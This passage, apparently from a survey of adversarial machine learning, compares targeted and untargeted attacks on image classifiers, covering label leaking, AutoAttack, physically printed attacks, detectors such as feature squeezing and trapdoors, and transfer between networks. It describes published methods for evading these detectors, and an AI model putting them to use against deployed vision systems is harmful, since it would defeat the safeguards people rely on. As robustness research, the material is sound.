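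All these figures measure lost accuracy, so the 1.5% in the table is compatible with any target match rate up to 98.5%.

### Label leaking

Kurakin's group trained on targeted examples because a network trained on FGSM examples had done better on attacked images than on clean ones. It correctly classified 87.0% of images attacked with FGSM at ε = 16, but only 76.6% of clean images. A real attack can't raise accuracy, since an attacker can always leave the image unchanged.

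The cause was the true label in FGSM's formula. Suppose the network would misclassify a photo of a husky as a malamute. FGSM computes the gradient of the loss for "husky", so the pattern of raised and lowered pixels depends on the correct label, which the network would not have predicted from the original photo. One-step perturbations are simple and predictable enough for the network to learn to recognise the label from the pattern. Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. They defined a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial example made with the true label but misclassifies one made without it.

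A step towards the least-likely class avoids label leaking because it depends only on the image and the network's output. A network trained and tested with such steps scored 77.3% on clean images and 72.0% on adversarial images at ε = 16, so adversarial accuracy was lower, as is normal. Leaking also disappeared when the attack was iterated, presumably because many small steps produce less predictable patterns. Leaking had gone unnoticed on MNIST, where an earlier adversarially trained network leaked only 79 labels in 10,000 test images.

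FGSM can also use the network's prediction instead of the true label. Kurakin's group recommended this for testing, but training on it barely helped. Networks trained that way scored 40.0% under ordinary FGSM at ε = 16, compared with 36.7% for an undefended network and 72.2% for one trained on steps towards the least-likely class. Training on steps towards random classes worked equally well, at 72.5%.

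### Why the untargeted attack stalled

At ε = 16, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 23.2% under the iterated untargeted attack and 1.5% under the targeted one. Any altered image that the network misclassifies after the targeted attack is also an untargeted adversarial example, so the untargeted attack missed adversarial examples for at least 21.7% of the images. Kurakin and colleagues did not explain why it missed them.

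The undefended network shows the same pattern, so adversarial training did not cause it. On that network, raising ε from 4 to 16 and the number of steps from 5 to 20 reduced accuracy only from 28.1% to 25.9%. At ε = 16, the true class was among the network's top five predictions for 28.8% of images, and it ranked first for nearly all of these. The attack therefore usually either pushed the true class out of the top five or left it in first place.

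A gradient that has rounded to zero, as on distilled networks, would produce this pattern. However, the standard training recipe for this network includes label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence by setting the target probability of the correct class slightly below one. Rounding is therefore a plausible cause, but it has not been established.

The targeted attack also had a disadvantage at small budgets, because the least-likely class tends to be far away. Kurakin's group repeated the adversarial training with six activation functions, the nonlinear operations between a network's layers. The untargeted attack reduced accuracy more on all six networks at ε = 2, but the targeted attack did so at ε = 16. One network's accuracy at ε = 2 was 26.7% under the untargeted attack and 47.0% under the targeted one. At ε = 16, it was 15.2% and 2.4%, respectively.

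The untargeted attack can also be the stronger one. In *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017) applied the same training method to MNIST. At a budget of 0.3, the trained network kept 89.0% accuracy under the iterated least-likely-class attack but only 60.2% under the iterated untargeted one. Both attacks reduced an undefended network to 0.0%. When Na and colleagues added a penalty for differences between the network's internal representations of clean and attacked images, accuracy rose to about 97% under the targeted attack and 89% under the untargeted one. Testing these networks only with least-likely targets would have considerably overstated their robustness.

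### Adversarial logit pairing

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) is a better-known case of a defence tested only with targeted attacks. Ordinary adversarial training teaches the network to label an attacked image of a cat "cat", but not to give it the same logits as the clean image. Logit pairing adds a penalty for the difference between the two images' logits. If the clean image has logits of 5, 1 and 0 and the attacked one has 3, 2 and 0, both get the same label, but the penalty is proportional to 2² + 1² = 5. The network trains on a mixture of clean images and PGD examples.

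Kannan and colleagues used only targeted attacks to train and test their ImageNet networks. They followed a recommendation by Athalye and others, who considered many untargeted errors on ImageNet too trivial to be meaningful. They tested with eight attacks that used random or least-likely targets, a budget of 16/255 and at most 10 steps. Under the worst attack, the network trained with a pairing penalty kept 27.9% accuracy, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training without the penalty and 1.5% for the earlier method of Kurakin's group.

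A few months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked the released network with PGD runs of up to 1,000 steps in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*. With random targets and the same budget, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network classified 98.6% of images as the target class. The remaining 0.8% must have been assigned to some other wrong class. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

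The number of steps made the difference. Engstrom and colleagues used the defenders' own test code and found that raising the number of steps from the default of 20 to 100 was enough to lower accuracy significantly. Plots of the loss around test images showed that logit pairing sometimes made the surface bumpier, so attacks needed more steps but still succeeded. Kannan's group acknowledged the result but said that their published figures came from different networks, which they had not released. The re-test therefore shows that the released network was not robust, and it casts doubt on the 27.9% figure without directly disproving it.

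Engstrom and colleagues also objected to the choice of test. Resistance to random targets is weak evidence for a defence, because the network may still give some other wrong answer. The advice to use targeted attacks on ImageNet networks was meant to make success strong evidence for an attack, but a defender who follows it sets himself an easier test. The choice made little difference here, because targeted and untargeted attacks both succeeded on nearly every image.

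### A targeted search for every class

Targets become useful for testing general robustness once the tester tries many of them and counts every error. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, call this the MultiTargeted attack. It works as follows:

1. List all the wrong classes or, to save time, only those with the highest logits.
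2. Take the first class on the list as the target t, and start from a random point within the budget.
3. Change the image in small steps that raise z_t − z_y, the target's logit minus the true class's, and clip after each step.
4. If the network gives any wrong label, whether or not it is t, record an error and stop.
5. Otherwise, repeat from step 2 with the next class on the list. The image counts as robust only if every run fails.

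Although each search is targeted, the attack as a whole is untargeted. An example with one feature shows why it can beat an ordinary untargeted search. The attacker can change the feature by any δ between −1 and 1. The true class has a logit of 0, class A has −1 + 0.8δ and class B has −1 − 1.2δ. Class A's logit reaches only −0.2, at δ = 1, but class B's reaches 0.2, at δ = −1, which changes the label. An untargeted search that raises the higher of the two wrong logits will raise A's from any positive starting point and end at δ = 1, with the label still correct. It succeeds only from negative starting points, so two random starts find the error 75% of the time. The MultiTargeted run for class B succeeds from any starting point.

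Gowal and colleagues ran the same kind of test on a million random linear classifiers with three classes. With two starts, an untargeted PGD attack found an error on 96.16% of the inputs that had one, and on 92.39% of those where only one wrong class was within reach. MultiTargeted always succeeded. They prove that it always will on any classifier with linear logits and a convex set of allowed changes, such as an L-infinity budget, if it makes one run per wrong class. The difference between two linear logits is itself linear, so a search can't get stuck at a local maximum below the global one, whereas the maximum of several such differences may have such a local maximum for each class.

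Adversarially trained deep networks tend to be nearly linear close to a given image. With 180,000 gradient computations per image for each method, untargeted PGD left a CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group with 44.51% accuracy at 8/255, and MultiTargeted left it with 44.05%. For a network trained by a related method called TRADES, the figures were 53.70% and 53.07%. On the MNIST network from Mądry's group, untargeted PGD was the stronger attack, leaving 88.21% accuracy compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted. Gowal's group found that this network is far from linear around its test images, so the attacker gains more from many random starts than from choosing targets.

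MultiTargeted also changed a comparison between two ImageNet networks from Xie's group, one of which had extra denoising layers. The denoising network did better than the plain one against random targets and against ordinary untargeted PGD, but the two were about equally robust under MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues suggest that the extra layers reduced the number of wrong classes an attack could reach. Suppose an attack can reach ten of the 999 wrong classes from each image on one network, and only one on another. An attack with a random target then succeeds about 1% of the time on the first network and 0.1% on the second, yet an attacker who accepts any error can fool both networks on every image. The second network is safer from an attacker with one particular target in mind, but its robust accuracy is no better.

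### The targeted parts of AutoAttack

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) built the same idea into AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks. The suite first runs an untargeted PGD attack on the cross-entropy loss. It then runs targeted versions of PGD and the boundary-seeking attack FAB against the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, and finishes with Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but ImageNet has 999 wrong classes, so most are not targeted.

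Both PGD attacks start with steps of 2ε and check their progress at set intervals. If too few recent steps have raised the loss, they halve the step size and return to the best image so far. The targeted PGD attack raises the following quantity, the targeted version of the Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR):

(z_t − z_y) / (z₍₁₎ − ½(z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)),

where z₍₁₎, z₍₃₎ and z₍₄₎ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest logits. Multiplying every logit by 15 multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction by 15 and leaves its value unchanged. A network therefore can't hide its gradient from this attack by inflating its logits, as defensive distillation did.

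Croce and Hein compared targeted and untargeted versions of the DLR attack on the same networks. The table gives the robust accuracy for six of these networks, named after the groups that trained them, and also includes the result of the untargeted cross-entropy attack. The budgets are about 8/255 for CIFAR-10, 4/255 for ImageNet and 0.3 for MNIST.

| Network | Untargeted, cross-entropy | Untargeted, DLR | Targeted, DLR |
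|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry's group | 44.75% | 46.03% | 44.28% |
| CIFAR-10, Carmon's group | 61.74% | 60.64% | 59.54% |
| CIFAR-10, Atzmon's group | 79.67% | 44.50% | 41.16% |
| CIFAR-10, Zhang and Xu | 71.40% | 49.40% | 37.54% |
| ImageNet, Engstrom's group | 31.0% | 32.0% | 27.7% |
| MNIST, Mądry's group | 90.57% | 89.75% | 90.57% |

Outside MNIST, the targeted DLR attack was stronger than the untargeted one on 35 of 36 networks, but on MNIST the untargeted attack was stronger on six of nine. For the 24 CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255, the targeted attack's median gain was about 2.8 percentage points over untargeted DLR, or 2.3 over the better of the two untargeted attacks. The comparison slightly favours targeting because the targeted DLR attack had nine runs per image and the untargeted one had five.

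On the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group, targeting lowered accuracy only about half a point more than the best untargeted attack did, consistent with what Gowal's group had found. The gain was much larger on some networks with unusual training methods, such as the one from Zhang and Xu. Even there, changing the untargeted loss from cross-entropy to DLR lowered the network's apparent robustness by 22 points, and targeting lowered it by only another 12. For the network from Atzmon's group, the figures were 35 and 3. Croce and Hein traced that network's apparent robustness to zero gradients, and dividing its logits by a constant was enough to make ordinary PGD effective.

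Some of the smaller gains may also come from varying the attack's objective rather than from targeting itself. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that switching between untargeted losses within a single PGD run lowers robust accuracy by 1.05 to 1.39 points on average. That is about as much as targeting gained on the network from Carmon's group.

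Croce and Hein also used targets to save time and memory. Untargeted FAB needs the gradients of every logit at each step, which is impractical with a thousand classes, while the targeted version needs only two. They kept one untargeted attack in the suite because it worked best against randomised defences. Lowering the network's confidence in the true class makes an error likely on every random draw, even if the wrong label varies.

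They tested 49 non-random networks from published defences. AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original papers for all but one, and more than 10 points lower for 13. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, has since adopted AutoAttack as its standard test, so its rankings depend heavily on targeted searches. The rankings show how many images a network classifies correctly under every attack, but not how often an attacker gets a chosen label. Defenders have trained more robust networks since 2020, so the accuracies above don't reflect the best available today.

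### Which attack is stronger

Lindqvist (2021), in *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples*, describes an open disagreement over whether targeted attacks are stronger than untargeted ones. On her reading, Carlini and Wagner hold that they are, while Kurakin and others, in a 2018 report on an attack competition, found even worst-case targeted attacks much weaker. Part of this disagreement is about the meaning of "stronger". Carlini and Wagner were describing how much control a successful attack gives the attacker, while the competition report, as Lindqvist presents it, was about how much damage the attacks do.

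Lindqvist compared targeted and untargeted attacks on small undefended networks, using one random target per image for the targeted attacks. On CIFAR-10, targeted PGD reduced accuracy from 84.3% to 44.9%, while untargeted PGD reduced it to 10.9%. With the Carlini and Wagner L2 attack, accuracy fell to 84.0% when targeted and 8.5% when untargeted. She concluded that targeted attacks are much weaker than untargeted ones.

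Several of her figures suggest that the attacks were not working properly. In Carlini and Wagner's own tests, their attack reached every target on undefended networks, which is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 84.0%. In a higher-confidence setting, her targeted version of the attack raised accuracy to 85.7%. On MNIST, 40 steps of untargeted PGD left 90.7% accuracy, the same as a single FGSM step, while Na's group reduced an undefended MNIST network's accuracy to 0.0% at the same budget. The direction of her result may well be right for random targets, but the size of the gap is not reliable.

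The next table sets her comparison beside the others. In every row, any wrong label counts as a success for the attacker.

| Study | Network | Targets tried per image | Accuracy, targeted | Accuracy, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindqvist | undefended, CIFAR-10 | one, random | 44.9% | 10.9% |
| Engstrom and colleagues | logit pairing, ImageNet | one, random | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Na and colleagues | adversarially trained, MNIST | one, least likely | 89.0% | 60.2% |
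| Kurakin and colleagues | adversarially trained, ImageNet | one, least likely | 1.5% | 23.2% |
| Gowal and colleagues | adversarially trained, CIFAR-10 | all nine | 44.05% | 44.51% |
| Croce and Hein | adversarially trained, CIFAR-10 | all nine | 44.28% | 46.03% |

With one target per image, the untargeted attack caused more errors in three of the four studies. The exception was the 2016 experiment, in which the untargeted search stalled. In both studies that tried all nine targets, the targeted searches caused more errors. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how many targets the tester tries, since a single target can easily miss the only class the attack can reach.

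Trying every target gives a better measure of robust accuracy, but it doesn't model an attacker who wants a particular answer. AutoAttack found errors on 55.96% of test images for the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group, including images that the network misclassified without any attack. By the bound for ten classes, an ideal attacker with a random target would succeed on at least 6.2% of images. The true figure could be several times higher, and robust accuracy alone is not enough to estimate it more closely. Of the six studies in the table, only Engstrom's re-test includes a target match rate for a defended network in its reported result, and that network's defence turned out to give almost no protection.

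### A network with proven robustness

These tests are also relevant to Katzir and Elovici's claim that a network cannot block targeted attacks and still learn. The CIFAR-10 network from Carmon's group classifies 89.69% of clean images correctly, and it still classifies 59.53% of images correctly under every attack in AutoAttack, including targeted searches for every wrong class. A stronger attack might lower the second figure.

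Croce and Hein's comparison includes one MNIST network that was trained so that its robustness could be proved mathematically, so the evidence doesn't depend on the strength of the attack. The network classifies 98.38% of clean images correctly, and the proof guarantees a robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at a budget of 0.3. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so the true value lies between these two figures. On at least 93.32% of the test images, no change within the budget produces any wrong label, including one an attacker chose in advance. This refutes the general claim that a network can't both learn and block targeted attacks, although only for an easy dataset. In 2020, methods that came with a proof were still well behind ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with large budgets.

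## Transformations, detectors and traps: where targeted attacks are easier to stop

In the white-box tests, the network received exactly the numbers the attacker had computed. In practice, something often comes between the attacker and the network, such as a camera, a compression program or a detector that rejects suspicious images. Targeted attacks have done worse than untargeted ones in some of these settings, mainly when the attacker hadn't planned for the obstacle.

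### Printing and photographing adversarial images

Kurakin and colleagues tested whether adversarial images still fool a classifier when photographed. They printed clean and attacked ImageNet images in pairs on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone, and cropped the pictures automatically. They took the photographs by hand in normal indoor light and deliberately did not control the angle or distance. They used a separate random sample of 102 images for each combination of attack and perturbation budget.

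They measured the result with a destruction rate. Among images that the network classified correctly when clean and wrongly after the attack, this is the share that it classifies correctly again after they are photographed. The table gives the rates at a budget of 16 brightness levels. The last two columns are estimates per 100 images, based on the published accuracies.

| Attack | Destruction rate | Fooled the network before the photograph | Still fooled it afterwards |
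|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 12.5% | 49 | 43 |
| Iterated, untargeted | 40.4% | 53 | 32 |
| Iterated, least-likely class | 72.2% | 78 | 22 |

Photographing the images reversed the order of the attacks' success rates. The targeted attack fooled the network most often on the original files but least often on the photographs. FGSM, the simplest of the three, lost only about an eighth of its successes. The attacks' destruction rates ranked the same at budgets of 2, 4 and 8.

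The 22 surviving errors in the last row include images given any wrong label, so at most 22 photographs received the target label.

### Aiming or iterating

The least-likely-class attack is both targeted and iterated, while FGSM is neither, so the iterated untargeted attack helps separate the two effects. The iterated untargeted attack used the same step size and number of steps as the targeted one, so the rise from 40.4% to 72.2% comes from the choice of target or from chance differences between the samples. Each rate is based on fewer than 100 images, so chance could account for several points of that rise, but hardly for all 32. The rise from 12.5% to 40.4% reflects iteration alone, because both of those attacks are untargeted.

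Kurakin and colleagues suggest that printing and photography easily disturb the finer changes that iterated attacks make. They don't explain why the targeted attack survived less often than the untargeted one. A further test suggests that the reason wasn't that the targeted attack had only just reached its distant class. When the test was limited to images that the network had misclassified with at least 80% confidence, the destruction rate for the least-likely class rose to 87.5%. The rate for the iterated untargeted attack also rose, to 60.0%, while FGSM's fell to 5.1%. Confidence on the original file was therefore a poor guide to whether an iterated attack would survive.

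The experiment included no one-step targeted attack and no target other than the least-likely class. It can't show whether attacks aimed at a nearer class, such as the runner-up, would have been equally fragile.

A larger test with artificial transformations ranked the attacks in the same order. Kurakin's group applied the transformations to the same 1,000 images for every attack, so differences between samples did not affect the comparison. Changes of brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the errors from either untargeted attack, and up to 20% of those from the targeted one. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid more, as many as 80% to 90% of the errors from iterated attacks, but no transformation undid all of them.

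### Attacks that plan for the transformation

Kurakin and colleagues made no attempt to help their images survive the camera, and they describe their success rates as a lower bound on what a specialised attack could achieve. The usual way to build such an attack is called expectation over transformation. At each step, the attacker applies several random transformations to the current image, such as rotations, blurs or changes of lighting, and averages the gradients. For a target t and m transformations T₁ to T_m, the step moves every feature against the sign of

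(1/m) · Σᵢ ∇J(Tᵢ(x), t).

A pattern that works only at one exact pixel alignment contributes little to this average, so the search tends to find patterns that work under most of the transformations. Each step requires m gradient computations instead of one.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, measured how much averaging gradients over a defence's randomness can help an attacker. They attacked a CIFAR-10 defence that hides random pixels and then reconstructs the image. An attack that ignored the randomness left the network with 35% accuracy. Averaging the gradient over 40 random masks at each step reduced accuracy to 15%.

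The best-known product of this method is a targeted attack. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues presented a 3D-printed turtle that an ImageNet classifier labelled as a rifle from most angles. Targeted attacks can therefore still work when photographed, but this is harder to achieve because the classifier must give the same wrong label in every photograph, whereas any wrong label will do for an untargeted attack.

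Sharif and colleagues (2016) tested both untargeted attacks (dodging) and targeted ones (impersonation) on face recognition, using eyeglass frames printed with adversarial patterns designed for real cameras. Kurakin's group points out that the glasses restrict which pixels the attacker can change but allow large changes to those pixels. An impersonator has to be taken for the same person throughout a video, while a dodger can be mistaken for different people from one video frame to the next.

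### Feature squeezing

Defenders can use the fragility of adversarial images to detect them. Feature squeezing, which Weilin Xu, David Evans and Yanjun Qi proposed in 2017, simplifies the input in several ways, for example by smoothing it or reducing the number of brightness levels. The network classifies the original and each simplified version. For each simplified version, the detector adds up the absolute differences between its class probabilities and the original's. If smoothing changes an image's probabilities from 0.9 for "dog" and 0.1 for "cat" to 0.3 and 0.7, the sum is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. The detector rejects the image if the largest sum exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises the false positive rate, which is the share of clean images rejected.

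*Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2019) tested feature squeezing against several targeted attacks by attackers unaware of the defense. At a 5% false positive rate on CIFAR-10, it detected 100% of the Carlini and Wagner examples, 69% of the PGD examples and 33% of the one-step examples. On a set of traffic signs, the rates were 100%, 71% and 45%. All three attacks were targeted, so the attack method alone made a large difference. These results partly fill the gap in the photograph experiment by showing that a one-step targeted attack can survive simple transformations fairly well. The comparison isn't exact, since the Carlini and Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that works, and small changes are easier to undo.

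Feature squeezing almost stops working once the attacker knows about it. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, report that it detected 73.7% of attacks on ImageNet at a false positive rate of 10% when the attacker was unaware of it. They then added a term to the targeted loss that penalises any difference between the network's outputs for the original and simplified images. Detection fell to 0.2% for PGD and 0.0% for the Carlini and Wagner loss. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, had already evaded ten other detectors by designing a loss for each.

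### Counting the steps to another class

Yu's group proposed a detector based on two properties of natural images. Random noise rarely changes their labels, but a gradient attack changes them within a few steps. An attacked image just across a class boundary fails the noise test because noise easily pushes it back. The attacker can pass that test by moving the image further into the wrong class, but a gradient attack then needs more steps to change its label again.

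The detector therefore makes three measurements:

1. It adds random noise and records how much the class probabilities change.
2. It runs targeted PGD towards a randomly chosen class and counts the steps until the network gives that class.
3. It runs untargeted PGD and counts the steps until the label changes.

If any of the three values is above its threshold, the detector rejects the image.

Against an informed attacker using targeted PGD on ImageNet, the untargeted step count alone detected at most 0.2% of attacks at a false positive rate of 20%, while the targeted step count detected between 20.5% and 72.4%, depending on the attacker's step size. On CIFAR-10, the untargeted count detected no attacks. Yu and colleagues explain that the network was so confident about clean images that an untargeted search needed many steps to change the labels of even these images. The same saturation defeated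 FGSM on distilled networks, but here it hinders the defender, because the defender is running the untargeted attack.

The next table gives the complete detector's lowest detection rate across three step sizes, again on ImageNet with a false positive rate of 20%. The attacker always knew how the detector worked.

| Attacker's loss | Targeted attack | Untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (PGD) | 49.0% | 99.4% |
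| Carlini and Wagner margin | 68.8% | 53.8% |

The detector caught nearly all the untargeted attacks that used cross-entropy, but only half of the targeted ones. With the margin loss, it caught more of the targeted attacks than the untargeted ones. An attacker free to choose the loss would do slightly better with a targeted attack, the reverse of the result in the photograph experiment.

The untargeted figures must overstate the detector's strength. Since 51% of the targeted PGD attacks escaped detection, the inclusion argument implies that an ideal untargeted attacker would escape at least about as often. Untargeted PGD probably did worse because the targeted version aimed at a moderate set of probabilities, copied from the clean image with the values for the true class and the target swapped. An untargeted loss has no such stopping point and may push the image so far into the wrong class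 that the detector can recognize the attack from the step counts.

All these tests allowed a change of 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which often visibly distorted the images. The detector also took about five seconds per clean image, and most of that time went to the untargeted count.

Tramèr and colleagues later found a flaw in how the detector counted steps. Its version of PGD left out the sign function, so the length of each step depended on the size of the gradient. The cross-entropy gradient can be 100,000 times smaller for a confident prediction than for an uncertain one, so the count partly measured the network's confidence instead of the distance to the boundary. They evaded the detector by making a high-confidence adversarial example with ordinary PGD and then searching along the straight line between it and the clean image. They often found a point on this line that was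 stable under noise but close enough to the boundary to pass the step counts. The search works the same way for targeted and untargeted attacks.

### Detectors for individual classes

Targeting a class can also make a detector easier to evade. Tramèr's group examined a defence by Yin and colleagues that uses one detector per class. If the classifier labels an image "dog", only the dog detector scores it, and rejects it if the score is too low. Yin and colleagues had used adversarial training to make each detector give low scores to altered images of other classes.

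Yin's group tested the defence with a two-stage untargeted attack. It first made the classifier give any wrong label, then raised the highest score among all the detectors for wrong classes. The classifier might output "dog" while the attack raised the score of the fox detector, which does not affect the decision. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose a target class, made the classifier give that label and raised the score of that class's detector. They repeated this for all nine wrong classes and kept the best result, as in the MultiTargeted attack. At a false positive rate of 5%, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

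The same defence can also run without a separate classifier, taking its label from the detector with the highest score. Searching over targets lowered this version's robust accuracy from 55% to 37%. Tramèr's group concludes that a good targeted loss is sometimes easier to write than a good untargeted one. When the defence uses a separate classifier, an attack must make the classifier and one particular detector agree on a wrong class, and fixing that class in advance makes the goal simple to express.

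### Trapdoors planted for chosen classes

Shan and colleagues tried to make targeted attacks easy to recognise rather than hard to carry out. They planted a weakness, called a trapdoor, for each class they wanted to protect. During training, the defender adds a faint pattern of small squares to images from other classes and teaches the network to label them as the protected class. When an attacker later alters an image to lower the loss for that class, exploiting the trapdoor is the easiest way to do it, so the attacked image produces much the same internal activity as an image with the pattern.

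The defender records the average activity of the layer before softmax for images that contain the trapdoor. This list of numbers, s, is the trapdoor's signature. For a new input whose activity is h, the detector computes the cosine similarity

(h · s) / (‖h‖ ‖s‖),

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. If the similarity to the signature of the predicted class is above a threshold, the detector rejects the input.

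This design suits a defender who fears one particular mistake, such as a stranger's face being accepted as an authorised user's. A single trapdoor protects that class, but it does not stop an untargeted attack that pushes the image into another class. Shan's group also protected every class, using up to 1,283 trapdoors in a face-recognition network, and accuracy on clean images fell by at most 1.04 percentage points. With every class protected, the detector caught at least 94% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate, across four datasets and six attack methods. All six methods were run as targeted attacks, and the attackers did not know about the trapdoors.

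Shan and colleagues also considered an attacker who removes the trapdoors from a copy of the network and builds adversarial examples on that copy. These examples made the protected network predict the target class at most 6.7% of the time. This figure excludes any that caused a different error.

An attacker who knows about the detector has two goals, a wrong label and a low similarity to the signature. Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, first combined both in a weighted sum and then found a better method. While the label is still correct, the attack changes the image to make it wrong. Once the label is wrong, the attack uses its steps to lower the similarity. Because the two goals often pull in opposite directions, Carlini removed from each label-changing step the part that would affect the detector. If a is the gradient for the label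 and d the gradient for the detector, the remaining direction is

a − d · (a · d) / (d · d).

With a = (3, 1) and d = (2, 0), this gives (0, 1). A small step in this direction still helps to change the label but does not change the detector's score.

Carlini broke the basic version of the defence in two and a half hours, reducing detection to 0% at a false positive rate of 10%, within the original budget of 8/255. The detector usually scored the attacked images as less suspicious than clean ones. The attacker didn't need to know the signature, because ordinary adversarial examples activate the trapdoor, and averaging their internal activity gives a good estimate of the signature.

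Carlini's formulas describe an untargeted attack, and his break did not show whether an attacker could also reach a chosen class. Shan's group had since changed the defence to compare only a random subset of the network's neurons, which cut the success rate of one of Carlini's attacks on MNIST from nearly 90% to 40%. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, then attacked a version with this randomisation on CIFAR-10, choosing a wrong class at random for each image. Their attack reached the target undetected 100% of the time at a false positive rate of 5%, compared with the 2% the defenders had originally reported. It still succeeded more than 90% of the time when the detector was strict enough to reject half of all clean images.

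Bryniarski and colleagues describe untargeted attacks as generally an order of magnitude easier than targeted ones. Trapdoors seemed especially suited to stopping targeted attacks, but they failed once someone designed a targeted attack to avoid them.

### A lure for untargeted attacks

*Tricking Adversarial Attacks To Fail* (Lindqvist, 2020) introduced Target Training, which sets a trap for untargeted attacks instead. It doubles the number of classes, so a ten-class network has twenty outputs. Every training image appears twice, unaltered, once with its true label and once with the label of a duplicate class. The network therefore learns to split its probability for a cat image between "cat" and "cat copy". To classify an image, the defender adds the two probabilities for each original class and picks the class with the highest sum.

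Suppose a clean image gets 0.51 for "cat" and 0.49 for "cat copy". An untargeted attack that looks for the smallest change can swap these scores by altering the image slightly. The attack then stops because the top label has changed, but the two scores still add up to 1.00 for cat, so the final answer is correct. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the untargeted Carlini and Wagner attack was 86.2% with Target Training and 8.9% without it. Under DeepFool, it was 86.6% with Target Training and 9.2% without it.

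Lindqvist lists targeted attacks among the things that could defeat the method and excludes them from its threat model. An attacker who aims at "dog" has no reason to stop at "cat copy". Even an untargeted attacker can avoid the lure by lowering the sum of the two cat probabilities, which the defender uses. Lindqvist assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works, but her evaluation doesn't include this attack.

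Her other results show that the protected network still had adversarial examples. When she tested it on untargeted examples made on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, its accuracy fell to 36.8% for PGD examples and 34.7% for high-confidence Carlini and Wagner examples. The undefended network had no duplicate classes to trap the attack, so the search continued until it found an error, which the protected network often shared.

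## Transfer between research models: why a chosen wrong answer rarely carries over

An attacker who can't inspect a model relies on it sharing mistakes with his surrogate, as Lindqvist's protected network did with an undefended one. Untargeted examples transferred well in the earliest tests on large networks. Targeted examples almost never produced the chosen label at first, and did so regularly only after researchers changed how they ran the attack.

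### The first measurements

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues measured transfer from one Inception v3 network to another that differed only in its random starting weights and the order of its training images. They also tested a newer design, Inception v4. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet images, changing each pixel value by at most 16 brightness levels, kept the altered images that fooled the first network, and counted how many of these the second network also misclassified.

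| Attack | To another Inception v3 | To Inception v4 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56% | 47% |
| Iterated, untargeted | 46% | 33% |
| Iterated, least-likely class | 13% | 9% |

The targeted attack fooled the surrogate on nearly every image, yet the second Inception v3 labeled 87% of them correctly. Taking many steps instead of one lowered the transfer rate by 10 points, and aiming at the least-likely class lowered it by another 33. The choice of target therefore reduced transfer more than iteration did here, whereas the two had similar effects in the photograph experiment. Any wrong label counts as transfer in these figures, so the second network can have assigned the chosen class to at most 13% of the images.

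The gap looks smaller for an attacker who submits every altered image, including those that failed on the surrogate. In that case, the second Inception v3 misclassified 52% of the FGSM images, 51% of the iterated untargeted ones and 32% of the targeted ones. But networks of this type misclassify more than a fifth of clean images, so the targeted attack may have added only about ten percentage points. Kurakin's group suggested that iterated attacks overfit, exploiting details of the surrogate's weights that other networks don't share.

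Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks*, counted how often the hidden network gave the chosen label. They used five ImageNet networks, ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ResNet-152, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They tested on 100 photographs that all five classified correctly, and for each photograph they hand-picked a target label far in meaning from the true one.

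With a single surrogate, the untargeted attack made the other networks misclassify 61% to 95% of the images. The targeted attack always produced the target label on the surrogate, but the other networks gave that label to only 0% to 4% of the images. Allowing larger changes to the images did not help. Targeted one-step attacks did worse, usually missing the target even on the network they were made for.

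### Attacking several surrogates at once

Liu's group reasoned that an image that fools several networks is more likely to fool another one. They averaged the surrogates' probabilities for the target and lowered the loss of that average. With k surrogates, the loss is

−log(α₁p_t⁽¹⁾ + α₂p_t⁽²⁾ + … + α_k p_t⁽ᵏ⁾),

where p_t⁽ⁱ⁾ is the probability that surrogate i gives the target, and the weights α add up to one. They attacked four of the five networks together, with equal weights, and tested the images on the fifth.

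When each network was hidden in turn, ResNet-50 gave the chosen label to 46% of the images, ResNet-101 to 43%, ResNet-152 to 38%, VGG-16 to 24% and GoogLeNet to 11%. The higher rates for the ResNets may be because two of their four surrogates were also ResNets, while VGG-16 and GoogLeNet had no closely related network among their surrogates.

These images differed more from the originals, with a root mean square change per pixel value of about 30 brightness levels, compared with about 23 for the single-surrogate attacks. The larger change is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, since larger changes had not helped the single-surrogate attacks. The untargeted version of the ensemble attack needed a change of only about 17 levels, and the hidden networks classified at most 6% of the resulting images correctly.

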